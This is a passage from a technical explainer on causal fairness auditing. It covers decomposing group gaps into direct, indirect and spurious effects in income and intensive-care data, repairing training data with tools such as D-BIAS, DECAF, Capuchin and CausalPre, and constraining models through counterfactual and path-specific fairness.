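In the second analysis, hours contributed 0.3 points, occupation contributed 0.8, and the confounders contributed 16.8, almost all of it through the relationship variable. Berarducci and colleagues interpret this result as showing no substantial discrimination, and speculate that the disparity is mainly an artefact of confounding by relationship.

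That reading is hard to accept. The relationship column records whether a person is a husband, a wife, unmarried and so on. Sex determines whether a married person is a husband or a wife, so the variable breaks the template's rule that the protected attribute must not cause a confounder. The formula also needs the incomes of female husbands and male wives, but the dataset has almost no such people.

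FAIRMIND still returns a number because it smooths sparse data. In effect, it adds two imaginary people to every combination of characteristics, one with each outcome, so a combination with no real people gets an income rate of 50 percent. The near-zero direct effect may therefore be partly a result of smoothing. Smoothing could also explain why the raw gap, which does not depend on the graph, changed between the two runs. So could dropping rows with missing values.

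The first graph also has weaknesses. It assumes that sex does not influence education, and its "direct" effect covers every path except the one through hours, including any path through occupation. The sixteen points are therefore the part of the gap that hours and education do not explain in this graph, and employers' treatment of women may account for only some of it.

The language model that writes FAIRMIND's report must follow a fixed structure and use only the figures it is given. Berarducci and colleagues compared this approach with giving a language model the raw data, using records of 395 school students. The model working from raw data miscalculated the total effect and drew a wrong conclusion about study time, the mediator. It also used 15,150 tokens, compared with 5,673 for FAIRMIND. Doing the arithmetic outside the language model prevents such errors and keeps personal records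 private. It doesn't protect against a badly chosen graph, and a fluent report may make a bad graph harder to notice.

### Deaths in intensive care

In a much larger study, *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025), Plečko, Secombe and colleagues compared deaths in hospital after admission to intensive care. They used doctors' knowledge to build the graph, then investigated a result that looked odd. The Australian data covered 1,035,890 patients in 181 hospitals from 2018 to 2024, including 38,736 Indigenous patients. The US data covered 38,844 white and African-American patients at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019, including 4,640 African-American patients.

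The confounders were age and sex, plus the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode in Australia. The mediators were chronic illness, the diagnosis on admission, the severity of the illness, and whether the admission was planned. In the results below, a positive figure means more deaths in the majority group:

| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap (majority minus minority) | −0.4 points | 0.8 points |
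| Spurious | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The raw gaps have opposite signs in the two countries, but the effect along each path has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their death rate. They were also in worse health and more often arrived as emergencies, which raised it. In both countries, the effect of poorer health outweighed the effect of youth. The raw gap in Boston is positive only because the direct effect there is larger.

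Surprisingly, the direct effect favoured minority patients, who were less likely to die than majority patients of the same age with similar illnesses. This does not by itself show that hospitals favour them. Plečko and colleagues found the advantage among patients admitted for medical reasons but not among surgical patients. They considered a biological cause unlikely because it should also show up in surgical patients and because the two minority populations have very different ancestry.

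Their preferred explanation is selection. When people have poor access to a family doctor, preventable conditions more often put them in intensive care, so the minority patients in intensive care include more of the milder cases. The Australian data fit this account. Indigenous people were 182 percent more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79 percent more likely to enter after emergency surgery, but 14 percent less likely after planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age and admission type, the direct advantage tended to be larger where this excess risk of admission was larger (a correlation of 0.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.68). In both countries, minority patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care.

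The correlation is moderate, and Plečko and colleagues point out that they did not measure how common each disease was in the population. Even so, the case is a good reason not to judge fairness by the sign of an effect. The advantage on the direct path and the advantage from being younger probably both reflect worse care before the patient reached the hospital.

### Effects that cancel

In Australia, effects of up to 2.7 points offset one another, leaving a gap of only 0.4. Plečko's 2026 study found the same pattern over time in 249,958 Australian patients followed for up to 180 days after admission. He treated survival to each day as a separate outcome and decomposed the gap at each one. The survival gap widened in favor of non-Indigenous patients for about three weeks, then shrank until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero after day 80.

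By day 50, the indirect effect had lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points, in a population where fewer than 10 percent died, and it was still growing at day 180. Their younger age and the direct path offset this effect, so a hospital that monitored only the raw gap would have concluded that the disparity disappeared within three months.

In the stylised university with α = −0.08, a direct penalty on men offset an indirect advantage. Effects can also cancel when there is no direct effect. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a firm hires accountants on a test score alone. Women do better than men of the same age, but older candidates also do better, and the women who apply are younger. The two differences are 14 points each, so they cancel and the overall gap between men and women is zero. Whether the firm should worry depends on why so few older women apply.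 They may have moved on to work they preferred or been driven out of the profession.

Comparisons at the individual level can also miss bias. In another of their examples, women's better performance at work is worth one extra unit of salary, but a biased executive adds one unit to every man's pay. Each employee therefore earns what they would have earned as the other sex. The salaries satisfy counterfactual fairness, although the women are underpaid for their work.

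Plečko and Bareinboim found a related problem in predictions made from the COMPAS data. They trained an ordinary model and three models designed to remove the raw gap between white and non-white defendants. All three greatly reduced the gap, but each still had at least one nonzero direct, indirect or spurious effect. A small gap in a corrected model may therefore mean that its effects offset one another.

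### Subgroups and intersections

Effects can also cancel out across groups of people. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the average direct effect is zero. Averaging over the women alone gives an effect of less than 4 points, because somewhat more of them are young than old. The full 20-point effect appears only when it is calculated separately for each age group.

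In their procedure, auditors therefore start by testing the direct effect in the whole population. If its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero, they count that as evidence of disparate treatment. If it includes zero, they repeat the test within groups of people who share the same confounder values. Within such a group, the spurious part drops out, so the gap has only direct and indirect parts.

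Effects are harder to measure within groups defined by a mediator. To find the indirect effect among people with permanent jobs, an auditor would need to know which of them would still have one if their sex were different, and no dataset records that. The direct effect among women with permanent jobs can still be computed under the template, because the calculation leaves their jobs as recorded and changes only how the lender treats them. The intensive-care study used this approach to estimate direct effects separately for medical and surgical patients.

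Effects can also cancel out when a protected attribute has more than two values. Berarducci and colleagues computed the total effect of race on income in the Adult dataset for six pairs of racial groups. The effects ranged from −12.6 to 9.5 points but averaged 0.6.

Checking every combination of characteristics by hand soon becomes impossible. Blau, Youngmann and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, present ExDis, a program that searches for the subgroups in which a gap between two groups is largest or reversed. The user supplies a causal graph and sorts the variables into those nobody can change, such as age and ethnicity, and those that could change, such as work experience. The search has three stages:

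1. ExDis lists the subgroups, defined by unchangeable characteristics, that make up at least a chosen share of the data. It begins with single characteristics and combines only the common ones, since a combination cannot be more common than its parts.
2. Within each subgroup, it looks for a changeable factor whose effect on the outcome differs most between the two groups, adjusting for the confounders in the graph.
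3. It selects a small number of results with large differences and limited overlap, so that the list does not describe the same people several times.

In a survey of software workers, data and business analysts earned $106,000 on average and back-end developers $96,000. ExDis picked out white respondents aged 25 to 34, among whom analysts averaged $115,000 and developers $105,000. In this subgroup, six to eight years of professional coding experience raised analysts' pay by about $44,000 but developers' pay by only about $10,000. In a US medical survey, men were less likely than other respondents to feel nervous often (37 against 45 percent). But among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctor had advised them to exercise, men were more likely to feel nervous often (47 against 43 percent).

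ExDis does not divide a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. A factor that affects two groups differently is not necessarily a mediator. For example, experience might raise analysts' pay more than the other group's even if both groups had equal amounts of it. An auditor could use ExDis to choose subgroups and then decompose the gap in each one.

### What small samples do to the estimates

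Each division of the data leaves fewer people to compare. If about half of each group gets a loan, a simple comparison of 10,000 women with 10,000 men has a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. With 100 of each, the margin is 14 points, nearly three times the 5-point direct effect in the loan file. An auditor would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. A file of 10,000 applicants divided by sex, four age bands, five ethnic groups and disability has 80 cells with an average of 125 people each, and the cells for the smallest minorities will have far fewer.

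Searching many subgroups also turns up false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 separate subgroups in which nothing is wrong, the chance that at least one 95 percent interval excludes zero is 64 percent. For the same reason, the most extreme Berkeley department looked much less remarkable once Bickel and colleagues allowed for the other 84. The largest differences found in a search also tend to be overestimates, because they are partly due to chance. An auditor can guard against both problems by keeping part of the data out of the search and re-estimating the selected effects on it.

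ExDis sets a minimum subgroup size, which helps, but the minimum applies to the two groups combined. A subgroup of 1,000 people could pass with 990 from one group and 10 from the other, and the small sample of 10 would limit how reliable the comparison is.

Some combinations of characteristics may occur in only one group, like the husbands in Adult. The formulas then require a rate that the data do not contain, and any figure used in its place comes from smoothing or from extrapolation by a model. Plečko and colleagues checked for this in the intensive-care data by removing up to 5 percent of patients, those whose group was easiest to predict from their other characteristics, and found that the decomposition barely changed.

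An effect can remain uncertain even in a large dataset. Plečko's 2026 study included 10,436 Indigenous patients. Its estimate of the direct effect on readmission was in the direction of more readmissions among them, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish the effect's size.

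## Repairing the training data

After measuring the unfair paths, auditors can try to change the data so that a model trained on it does not learn the unfair part of the gap. Many repairs shrink the gap, but whether they also remove the unfairness depends on how well they suit the fault that produced the gap.

### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Repair | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
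| The recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group | Relabel, or choose a better outcome | The new labels must come from a source without the same bias |
| Some kinds of people are missing | Collect new records | A lender, for example, would have to approve people it used to reject |
| Some kinds of people are present but too rare | Reweight, so that their records count for more | A few records may end up carrying most of the weight |
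| A variable carries unfair influence, and the decision can do without it | Drop the variable | Other variables may stand in for it |
| The protected attribute unfairly influenced a recorded value | Regenerate the value with that arrow removed | The graph and its equations must be roughly right |

A repair that fixes one fault may do nothing for another. In the earlier police example, new records would contain the same error, and reweighting the groups to equal size would leave their recorded offending rates at 10 and 5 percent. Reweighting also fails in the lending example, because the file has no unreliable applicants from the disfavoured group to weight more heavily.

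### Dropping a column or deleting an arrow

The loan file from the previous section has a raw gap of 16.6 points, of which 5.0 are direct, 8.0 run through permanent jobs and 3.6 come from age. Suppose the file contains equal numbers of men and women, and a lender trains a model on it to predict each applicant's chance of approval.

The simplest repair is to drop the sex column, which leaves a gap of about 12.0 points between the predictions for men and women. Age and job still differ between men and women, which accounts for 11.6 points. The other 0.4 points arise because age and job partly predict sex. Men make up 68 percent of the older applicants with permanent jobs but 32 percent of the younger applicants without them. A model without the sex column spreads the lender's 5-point favouritism towards men over everyone of the same age and job status. It therefore adds 3.4 points for older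 applicants with permanent jobs and 1.6 for younger applicants without them. On average, men gain 2.7 points and women 2.3.

An auditor can instead delete the arrow from sex to approval and regenerate the approvals. The equation for approval is 0.2 + 0.05X + 0.1Z + 0.4W, and replacing X with its average of 0.5 gives 0.225 + 0.1Z + 0.4W. The gap is now exactly 11.6 points, the sum of the indirect and spurious parts. Deleting the arrow from sex to job as well gives men and women of the same age the same chance of a permanent job, which leaves only the 3.6 points from age.

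The value that replaces X is a policy choice. Using the average keeps the overall approval rate at 47.5 percent, but men's rate falls from 55.8 to 53.3 percent while women's rises from 39.2 to 41.7. Treating everyone as the lender treats men would leave men's rate unchanged and raise women's to 44.2 percent. The gap is 11.6 points either way, but the lender would make more loans under the second option.

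These figures describe the repaired file. New applicants still come from a world in which men more often have permanent jobs, so a model trained on the repaired file can produce a larger gap when the lender uses it:

| Repair | Gap in the file's approvals | Gap in predictions for new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None (model uses sex) | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Drop the sex column | 16.6 | 12.0 |
| Delete sex → approval | 11.6 | 11.6 |
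| Delete sex → approval and sex → job | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| Delete sex → approval and job → approval | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Deleting the arrow from sex to job does not reduce the indirect gap among new applicants, because the model still learns that a permanent job is worth 40 points. To remove that gap, the auditor has to delete the arrow from job to approval or adjust new applicants' data in the same way as the training data. Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) warn in *DECAF* that a model can look fair on a held-out part of the repaired data and still treat groups unequally in use.

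Some datasets never had a column for the protected attribute, often for legal reasons, so the auditor must first find the variables that stand in for it. *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) uses complaints to find them. If the complaints an auditor has flagged all come from one group, the protected attribute is constant among them. So if two columns are associated in the full data but can be made independent among the complaints, that attribute is likely to be a cause of both. The method fails if the complaints come from more than one group.

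### Editing the graph by hand with D-BIAS

Ghai and Mueller (2022), in *D-BIAS*, built an interactive tool that lets a user delete arrows and download the repaired data. It works in five steps:

1. **Learn a graph.** The PC algorithm draws a first graph, and the tool fits a linear model that predicts each variable from its direct causes.
2. **Correct the graph.** The user adds, removes, directs or reverses arrows. After each change, the tool shows whether the graph fits the data better or worse.
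3. **Act on unfair arrows.** The tool lists every directed path from the protected attribute to the outcome. The user decides which arrows are unfair and deletes or weakens them.
4. **Resimulate the affected columns.** The tool generates new values for the variable at the head of each changed arrow and for everything downstream of it. It copies all other columns unchanged.
5. **Rescale.** The tool adjusts each new column so that its overall distribution stays close to the original one.

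For a numerical variable with a single cause x, the fourth step uses the equation

new value = c + αβx + (1 − α)βr.

Here c is a constant, β is the strength of the arrow, and α is the share of that strength the user keeps, so α = 0 deletes the arrow. The term r is a random number with the same mean and spread as x. Without r, deleting a variable's only arrow would give everyone the same value for that variable.

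In an invented hiring dataset, rescaling after the arrow from gender to university subject was removed raised the number of women in computer science from 135 to 389 and lowered the number of men from 799 to 545. The total stayed at 934, so the tool had in effect moved 254 places from men to women. If a real dataset were changed this way, its individual rows would no longer describe real people.

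Ghai and Mueller's main test used 3,000 people from the Adult dataset. In this sample, 31 percent of men and 12 percent of women earned more than $50,000. The learned graph had seven undirected edges and an arrow from marital status to gender. They reversed the arrow, then found four paths from gender to income, running through marital status, type of employer and working hours. They deleted the three arrows from gender to these variables but kept the arrow from hours to income, which they considered fair.

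| | Sex column dropped | D-BIAS repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in high incomes | 19 points | 6 points |
| Gap in false negative rates | 18 points | 2 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 23 points | 2 points |
| Accuracy | 82% | 75% |
| Distortion | 0% | 12% |

The share of women with high incomes rose to 21 percent. The 12 percent distortion is the average distance between each original row and its repaired version, on a scale where 0 means identical, not the share of rows that changed. A milder repair deleted the arrow to marital status and weakened the arrows to type of employer by 25 percent and to hours by 75 percent. It left a gap of 9 points with 11 percent distortion.

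Ghai and Mueller scored accuracy against the original income labels, which contain the gap that the repair removes. A repaired model loses accuracy whenever it differs from those labels, even when the difference isn't a mistake, so the drop from 82 to 75 percent doesn't measure how much useful information the repair destroyed. The 6-point gap also calls for caution because it was measured in the regenerated labels. A model trained on them could still favor people who are married or work long hours, and among real people both correlate with being a man.

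The tool can also compare groups defined by more than one attribute. To compare Black women with white men, Ghai and Mueller repeated the deletions for gender and also removed the arrows from race to type of employer and marital status. The share of Black women with high incomes more than doubled, the share of white men with high incomes fell modestly, and every fairness measure improved.

The results were weaker on COMPAS. Deleting the arrows from race to prior offences and to the degree of the charge nearly eliminated the gaps in error rates, but the gap in recorded reoffending fell only from 12.1 to 11.1 points. Age is a likely reason, since white defendants in the dataset are older on average and the repair didn't change the age column. Ghai and Mueller suggest that missing proxies or overly simple linear equations can also leave part of a gap.

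In a user study, ten people, mostly computer scientists without a background in fairness, used D-BIAS and an automated tool that looked the same. The automated tool was a mock-up that always produced D-BIAS's best results, so the two differed only in how people worked with them. All ten completed the five set tasks. They rated D-BIAS higher for trust, accountability and interpretability, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding. The study is small, and people may trust a tool more when they control it, even if their corrections are wrong.

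That control can also make the data more biased. When Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of the arrows from gender to marital status and from marital status to income, the share of women with high incomes fell to 1 percent and the gap between men and women grew from 19 to 37 points. Two participants had worried that biased users might do this. The tool logs changes, but the log helps only if someone else reads it.

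### Generating a new dataset with DECAF

DECAF, which van Breugel and colleagues designed, replaces the whole dataset with a synthetic one. Each column has its own neural network, which receives only that column's direct causes in the graph. The networks fill in each record with causes before effects. During training, another network learns to tell synthetic records from real ones, and the generating networks improve until it no longer can.

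DECAF removes arrows after training, while it generates data. To remove the arrow from sex to approval, it gives the approval network a substitute value for sex, such as a random draw or "male" for everyone, and keeps the person's own sex in the record. One trained system can therefore produce datasets that meet different standards of fairness.

Van Breugel and colleagues worked out which arrows each standard requires them to delete. They look at the arrows into the outcome, which avoids the trap in the loan file:

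- **No direct use of the protected attribute.** Delete sex → approval, which leaves 11.6 points in the loan file.
- **Influence only through accepted variables.** If only age is acceptable, delete job → approval as well, which leaves 2.0 points.
- **Equal approval rates.** Delete age → approval too, because age is associated with sex. This leaves no gap.

They tested the versions on the full Adult dataset by training a model on each synthetic dataset and applying it to the original data. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so random guessing scores 0.5. FairGAN is an earlier generator of fair data that does not use a causal graph.

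| Training data | Ranking accuracy | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 18.0 points |
| FairGAN | 0.77 | 9.7 points |
| DECAF, no arrows removed | 0.78 | 19.8 points |
| DECAF, no direct use of sex | 0.77 | 5.4 points |
| DECAF, accepted variables only | 0.77 | 3.9 points |
| DECAF, equal rates | 0.67 | 0.1 points |

Most of the gap disappeared when DECAF removed direct use of sex. The same repair would have changed nothing under Ghai and Mueller's graph of Adult, which had no direct arrow from gender to income. The two teams used different samples and learned different graphs, and the credibility of each repair depends on the credibility of its graph.

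To avoid scoring a repair against biased labels, van Breugel and colleagues ran a second experiment on credit approval records. They picked one ethnic group at random and changed some of its approvals to denials, then trained models on data generated from the falsified records and scored them on the originals. Without any arrows removed, ranking accuracy fell as the falsification increased. With the false arrow removed, DECAF beat FairGAN on accuracy and matched it on fairness. Removing bias can therefore improve accuracy when the auditor scores the model against better labels, but auditors usually don't have such labels outside an experiment.

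### Repairing rows without a full graph

Auditors usually check whether a causal graph fits the data. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (Salimi, Howe and Suciu, 2019) proposes the reverse, making the data fit a fair graph. An auditor cannot change how the data were produced, but can edit them until they satisfy the independence that such a graph would imply.

*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a working system. The user sorts the variables into admissible and inadmissible ones instead of drawing a graph. The protected attribute is allowed to influence the outcome only through the admissible variables. Capuchin then adds and deletes rows until the outcome is independent of the protected attribute and the inadmissible variables among people with the same admissible values. Suppose 40 men and 40 women apply to a department, which admits 24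 of the men and 16 of the women. Deleting four admitted men and four rejected women, and duplicating four rejected men and four admitted women, gives 20 admissions out of 40 for each sex.

Finding the smallest such repair is computationally hard, so Capuchin offers several methods. One uses a logic solver to decide whether to include each possible row. The solver must satisfy the independence conditions, and each change to the data adds a penalty. Another method approximates each table of counts by multiplying one set of row values by one set of column values, which makes the rows and columns independent.

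In the Adult dataset, Salimi and colleagues classed marital status as inadmissible, and education, occupation, hours and age as admissible. They measured bias by comparing men's and women's odds of a high predicted income among people with the same admissible values. A partial repair with the logic solver removed almost half the bias and lowered accuracy by 1 percent. Dropping sex and marital status reduced bias about as much as the full repairs did but lowered accuracy much more. Repairs also reduced bias on COMPAS and sometimes improved accuracy, which the researchers attribute to less overfitting.

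Capuchin can also make fair data unfair. In the earlier invented admissions example, departments seemed to discriminate only because women's choice of department depended on their preparation and men's did not. If department is admissible and the dataset has no column for preparation, Capuchin would equalise men's and women's admission rates within each department, so that equally prepared people would be treated unequally. This problem is harder to notice without a causal graph.

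Such repairs are also slow and damage relationships among the remaining columns. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) tackles both problems. In the paper's example, an employer prefers men for manual work regardless of strength. A repair that enforces only independence can produce data in which every woman is weak and every man is strong. The hiring decisions then look justified, but the link between sex and strength is false.

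CausalPre also asks the user to sort the variables, and it needs no graph. It keeps the relationships among all columns except the outcome, then generates new outcomes using only permitted variables:

repaired data = P(all other columns) × P(outcome | permitted columns).

Estimating the first term directly is impossible for large tables, since 20 columns with 10 values each have 10²⁰ combinations. CausalPre therefore puts strongly related columns into small, overlapping groups. It generates one group at a time, using the shared columns to keep the groups consistent.

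On a census dataset with 196,130 rows and 28 columns, this took under two minutes, while Capuchin's logic solver did not finish in eight hours. Discrimination, measured much as in Capuchin, fell by 77 percent with logistic regression, 69 percent with a random forest and 59 percent with a neural network. Zheng and colleagues think more flexible models pick up finer traces of the original bias. Ranking accuracy fell by less than 0.7 percent. On Adult, CausalPre's ranking accuracy was on average 1.67 percent better than that of Capuchin's table method, with similar or better fairness. However, Zheng and colleagues had to adapt Capuchin to their setting, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

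The permitted columns can still retain some bias. If age is the only permitted column in the loan file, the formula leaves a gap of 4.1 points, of which 3.6 is the spurious effect of age. The other 0.5 arises because older applicants are more often men, so the higher approval rate for older people includes some of the advantages that men had. Zheng and colleagues would count the result as fair because all the influence passes through a permitted column.

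### When balancing groups and labels works

Balancing is popular because it seems to need no causal assumptions at all. An auditor can balance the labels, the groups, or both jointly. Making men and women equally numerous does not make their approval rates equal. Joint balancing does, by giving each record the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label together).

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that joint balancing is not in general the same as deleting an arrow. In the loan file, for example, the lender approves 75 percent of men and 70 percent of women among applicants who are 40 or over and have permanent jobs. Joint balancing gives approved men a weight of 0.85 and approved women a weight of 1.21, and the overall gap in approvals becomes zero. But in this group, the weighted approval rates are 68 percent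 for men and 77 percent for women, so the direct effect has changed sign. A model trained on the balanced file without the sex column still has a gap of 11.1 points in its predictions for new applicants, barely less than the 12.0 without balancing.

Joint balancing works best when the label causes the features, as a disease causes signs on a scan, and when the group and the label are associated only through some outside cause. Each feature must also depend on the label or the group but not both. Schrouff and colleagues built such a case from images of handwritten digits, with a strip of red or blue noise added at the top. The model had to tell small digits from large ones, and in the unbalanced data the colour usually gave the answer away. They then altered the images to break the conditions, and ran a further test on Amazon reviews. In the test data below, colour or its equivalent had no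 association with the label:

| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy in worst group | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 72% | 38% | 0.54 |
| Digits, jointly balanced | 88% | 84% | 0.02 |
| Digits with a second marker, jointly balanced | 65% | 56% | 0.09 |
| Digits with colour partly set by the digit, jointly balanced | 67% | 0% | 0.55 |
| Reviews, labels balanced | 56% | 9% | 0.54 |
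| Reviews, jointly balanced | 58% | 40% | 0.06 |

Balancing on colour could not remove the shortcut that the second marker, a green cross, provided. When the digit partly determined the colour, balancing made colour and label independent overall, but the model could still exploit how they combined in each image.

In the reviews test, the text of a review causes its label, which records whether readers found the review helpful. Schrouff and colleagues changed the spelling of common words to mark two artificial groups and linked the groups to the labels. Joint balancing narrowed the gap between the groups but created a dependency between text and group, which had been independent. Both were connected to the label, which made it a collider. Weighting records by their labels therefore opened the path between text and group.

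This dependency can cause a later repair to reduce accuracy. A training penalty that makes predictions independent of the group would have been harmless on the original reviews, because the useful parts of the text were not associated with the group. In the balanced reviews they were, so the penalty forced the model to discard useful information. At similar penalty strengths, models trained on the balanced reviews were less accurate than those trained on the original ones.

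Schrouff and colleagues also show how an auditor can look for the cause of a failure without a full graph. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, about half of the women but only 7 percent of the men have blond hair. Joint balancing raised a hair-colour model's accuracy in its worst group from 31 to 67 percent, still below its overall accuracy of 84 percent. Starting from a model trained on other images helped only slightly more, which suggested that poor image features were not the main problem. A training penalty on the original photographs cut accuracy in the worst group to 15 percent. In the digit experiments, a penalty had done similar harm when there was a second marker but had helped when the digit influenced the colour. The researchers therefore suspect that another attribute in the photographs is associated with hair colour, and suggest balancing on all recorded attributes together.

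## Constraining the model instead of changing the data

Developers who cannot repair a dataset, or do not trust the repair, can instead restrict what a model learns from it. Some restrictions apply to each person's prediction, some to chosen causal paths, and some only to the overall gap between groups. The restrictions that require the least causal knowledge also give the weakest fairness guarantees.

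### Predicting from what the attribute did not cause

The best-known restriction is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define for a model's prediction Ŷ. Write Ŷ(x′) for the prediction a person would get if their protected attribute had been x′ and everything it influences had changed to match. The prediction is counterfactually fair if

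P(Ŷ(x) = y | X = x, features) = P(Ŷ(x′) = y | X = x, features)

for every possible prediction y and every other value x′. Both sides start from the same person's real record, so the rule compares that person with an imagined version of themselves and not with somebody else.

A model meets the rule if it uses only variables that the attribute does not influence, since those would have been the same. In the loan file from the earlier sections, only age qualifies. A model restricted to age would predict a 58 percent chance of approval for applicants aged 40 or over and 37 percent for everyone else. To recover more information, Kusner and colleagues allow stronger assumptions, in three levels:

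- **Level 1** uses only recorded variables that the protected attribute does not influence.
- **Level 2** adds an unrecorded background factor, such as a student's knowledge, and infers its likely values from the person's record.
- **Level 3** writes each feature as a part due to the protected attribute plus a personal remainder, and predicts from the remainder.

At the second and third levels, the model requires the protected attribute. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else, so an insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges them. Suppose a taste for red equals X + U, where U is aggressiveness and X is 1 for that race and 0 otherwise. A driver with a taste of 1 then has an aggressiveness of 0 if X = 1 and 1 if X = 0. The insurer has to subtract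 X from the taste to recover U, which an ordinary linear regression that includes race does automatically.

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They assumed that race and sex influence all of these, which left nothing to use at level 1. The typical errors of the other models were:

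| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Level 3 (personal remainders) | 0.918 |
| Level 2 (inferred knowledge) | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were 5 to 6 percent larger than the full model's. Part of that increase is intended, because the test scored every model against grades that Kusner and colleagues believe are biased.

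The level 3 model makes a strong assumption about what the groups' averages mean. Suppose earlier grades average 3.3 in one group and 3.0 in another. If one student from each group has a 3.3, their remainders are 0 and 0.3, and the model rates the second student as stronger. This is right if group membership lowered the second student's grades by exactly 0.3. Kusner and colleagues concede that data, even from experiments, generally cannot confirm equations of this kind, and they call such models provisional.

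### Salaries that satisfy the rule and underpay women

The earlier example of the biased executive shows how the rule can miss discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim write the firm as two equations, with X = 1 for men:

performance = −X + U₁

salary = X + performance + U₂

Substituting the first into the second gives salary = U₁ + U₂. Sex does not appear in the result, so the salaries satisfy the rule even though a man earns one unit more than a woman with the same performance.

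Silva (2024), who co-invented the criterion, replies to this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva says the inventors designed it for building predictors and had little interest in using it to diagnose existing outcomes such as these salaries. A developer should first choose which information a prediction may carry. A developer who accepts the path from sex to performance can use a path-specific version of the criterion and predict from performance itself.

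The reply clarifies the purpose of the criterion, but the original version still does badly here. Its best predictor of salary is U₁, which equals X + performance. A model built on U₁ would give a man one unit more than a woman with the same performance, as the executive does. Removing the executive's bias requires accepting the path through performance, and the criterion does not determine whether to accept it. Silva also questions why anyone would predict salaries at all. A firm could predict performance and set pay from it by a published rule.

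A second problem is that an auditor cannot tell from the firm's records whether the salaries satisfy the rule. Plečko and Bareinboim construct another model that has the same graph and produces the same data. In the first model, a man who performs one unit above the male average would, as a woman, have performed one unit above the female average. In the second, he would have performed one unit below it, and his salary would have been two units lower. They prove that individual effects like this are not identifiable when there is a mediator, even if the auditor knows the whole graph. Kusner and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the developer to supply the equations.

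### Constraining chosen paths

Most audits accept some paths and reject others. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along the rejected paths. To remove it, the developer looks for the model that fits the data best under the constraint that the estimated unfair effect stays between two limits close to zero. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* describes the result as a "fair world", a distribution close to the real one but without the unfair effect.

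As with the repaired loan file, new applicants still come from the unfair world. According to *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), Nabi and Shpitser address this by translating each new applicant's record into the fair world before making a prediction.

Finding the effect of a single path requires a mixture of real and imagined values. Suppose sex affects education E and job W, education also affects job, and all three affect loan approval. To isolate the path sex → job → approval, Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) works backwards from the outcome, using the new value of sex along that path and the old value everywhere else:

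Y(x0, E(x0), W(x1, E(x0)))

The lender treats the applicant as x0 and sees the education of an x0, but sees the job that an x1 with that education would have. Depending on its position in the graph, a hidden common cause can make the effect unidentifiable. Methods such as *PC-Fairness* (2019) then compute bounds on the effect instead.

Constraints also reduce accuracy, and a developer may want to know which one reduces it most. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) attributes a share of the increase in squared error to each effect removed.

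### Tuning slopes along each path

Blocking a path can distort the paths that remain. When the lender dropped the sex column, for example, age and job partly stood in for it. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) therefore requires both that the attribute have no effect on the prediction along rejected paths and that it have the same effect as in the data along accepted paths.

Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, adapt this idea to continuous attributes such as age, for which a developer would otherwise have to compare endless pairs of values. They work with slopes, meaning how fast the prediction changes as one input changes. Their method first trains an ordinary neural network on all the direct causes of the outcome. It then adjusts a copy of the network to minimise the sum of three terms:

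- how far the copy's predictions are from the original's
- the size of the copy's slope for the protected attribute, times a chosen weight
- the difference between the copy's and the original's slopes for the accepted variables, times a second weight

Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor can satisfy both demands exactly only if the effect of the accepted variable does not depend on the protected attribute. Their proof uses derivatives, but the loan file illustrates the idea with two-valued variables. In the original file, a permanent job adds 40 points for everyone, so a lender can ignore sex and still give the job its true value. In the later variant, it adds 40 points for men and 30 for women, so no predictor that ignores sex can match both values.

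They simulated both situations with 500 datasets at each of six noise levels. In the first, the outcome was −X + Z + W plus noise, and only the direct effect of X was unfair. Penalising that effect alone distorted the slopes for Z and W. (With exact least squares, leaving out X would lower the slope for W from 1 to 0.4 and for Z from 1 to 0.8.) With both penalties, increasing the weights brought all the slopes closer to their targets. In the second situation, the outcome was the product of X, Z and W, so the two penalties conflicted. Increasing the weights reduced the unfair slope but did not bring the accepted slopes closer to their true values.

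The method needs a causal graph but no equations, which makes it much less demanding than counterfactual fairness. The main version handles only direct unfair effects. For longer paths, the developer has to replace the variables along the path one after another.

### Forcing the raw gap to zero

Many fairness methods need no graph because they simply train the model to give both groups the same average prediction. In the loan file, the most accurate linear model with no raw gap is

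prediction = 0.283 − 0.116X + 0.1Z + 0.4W.

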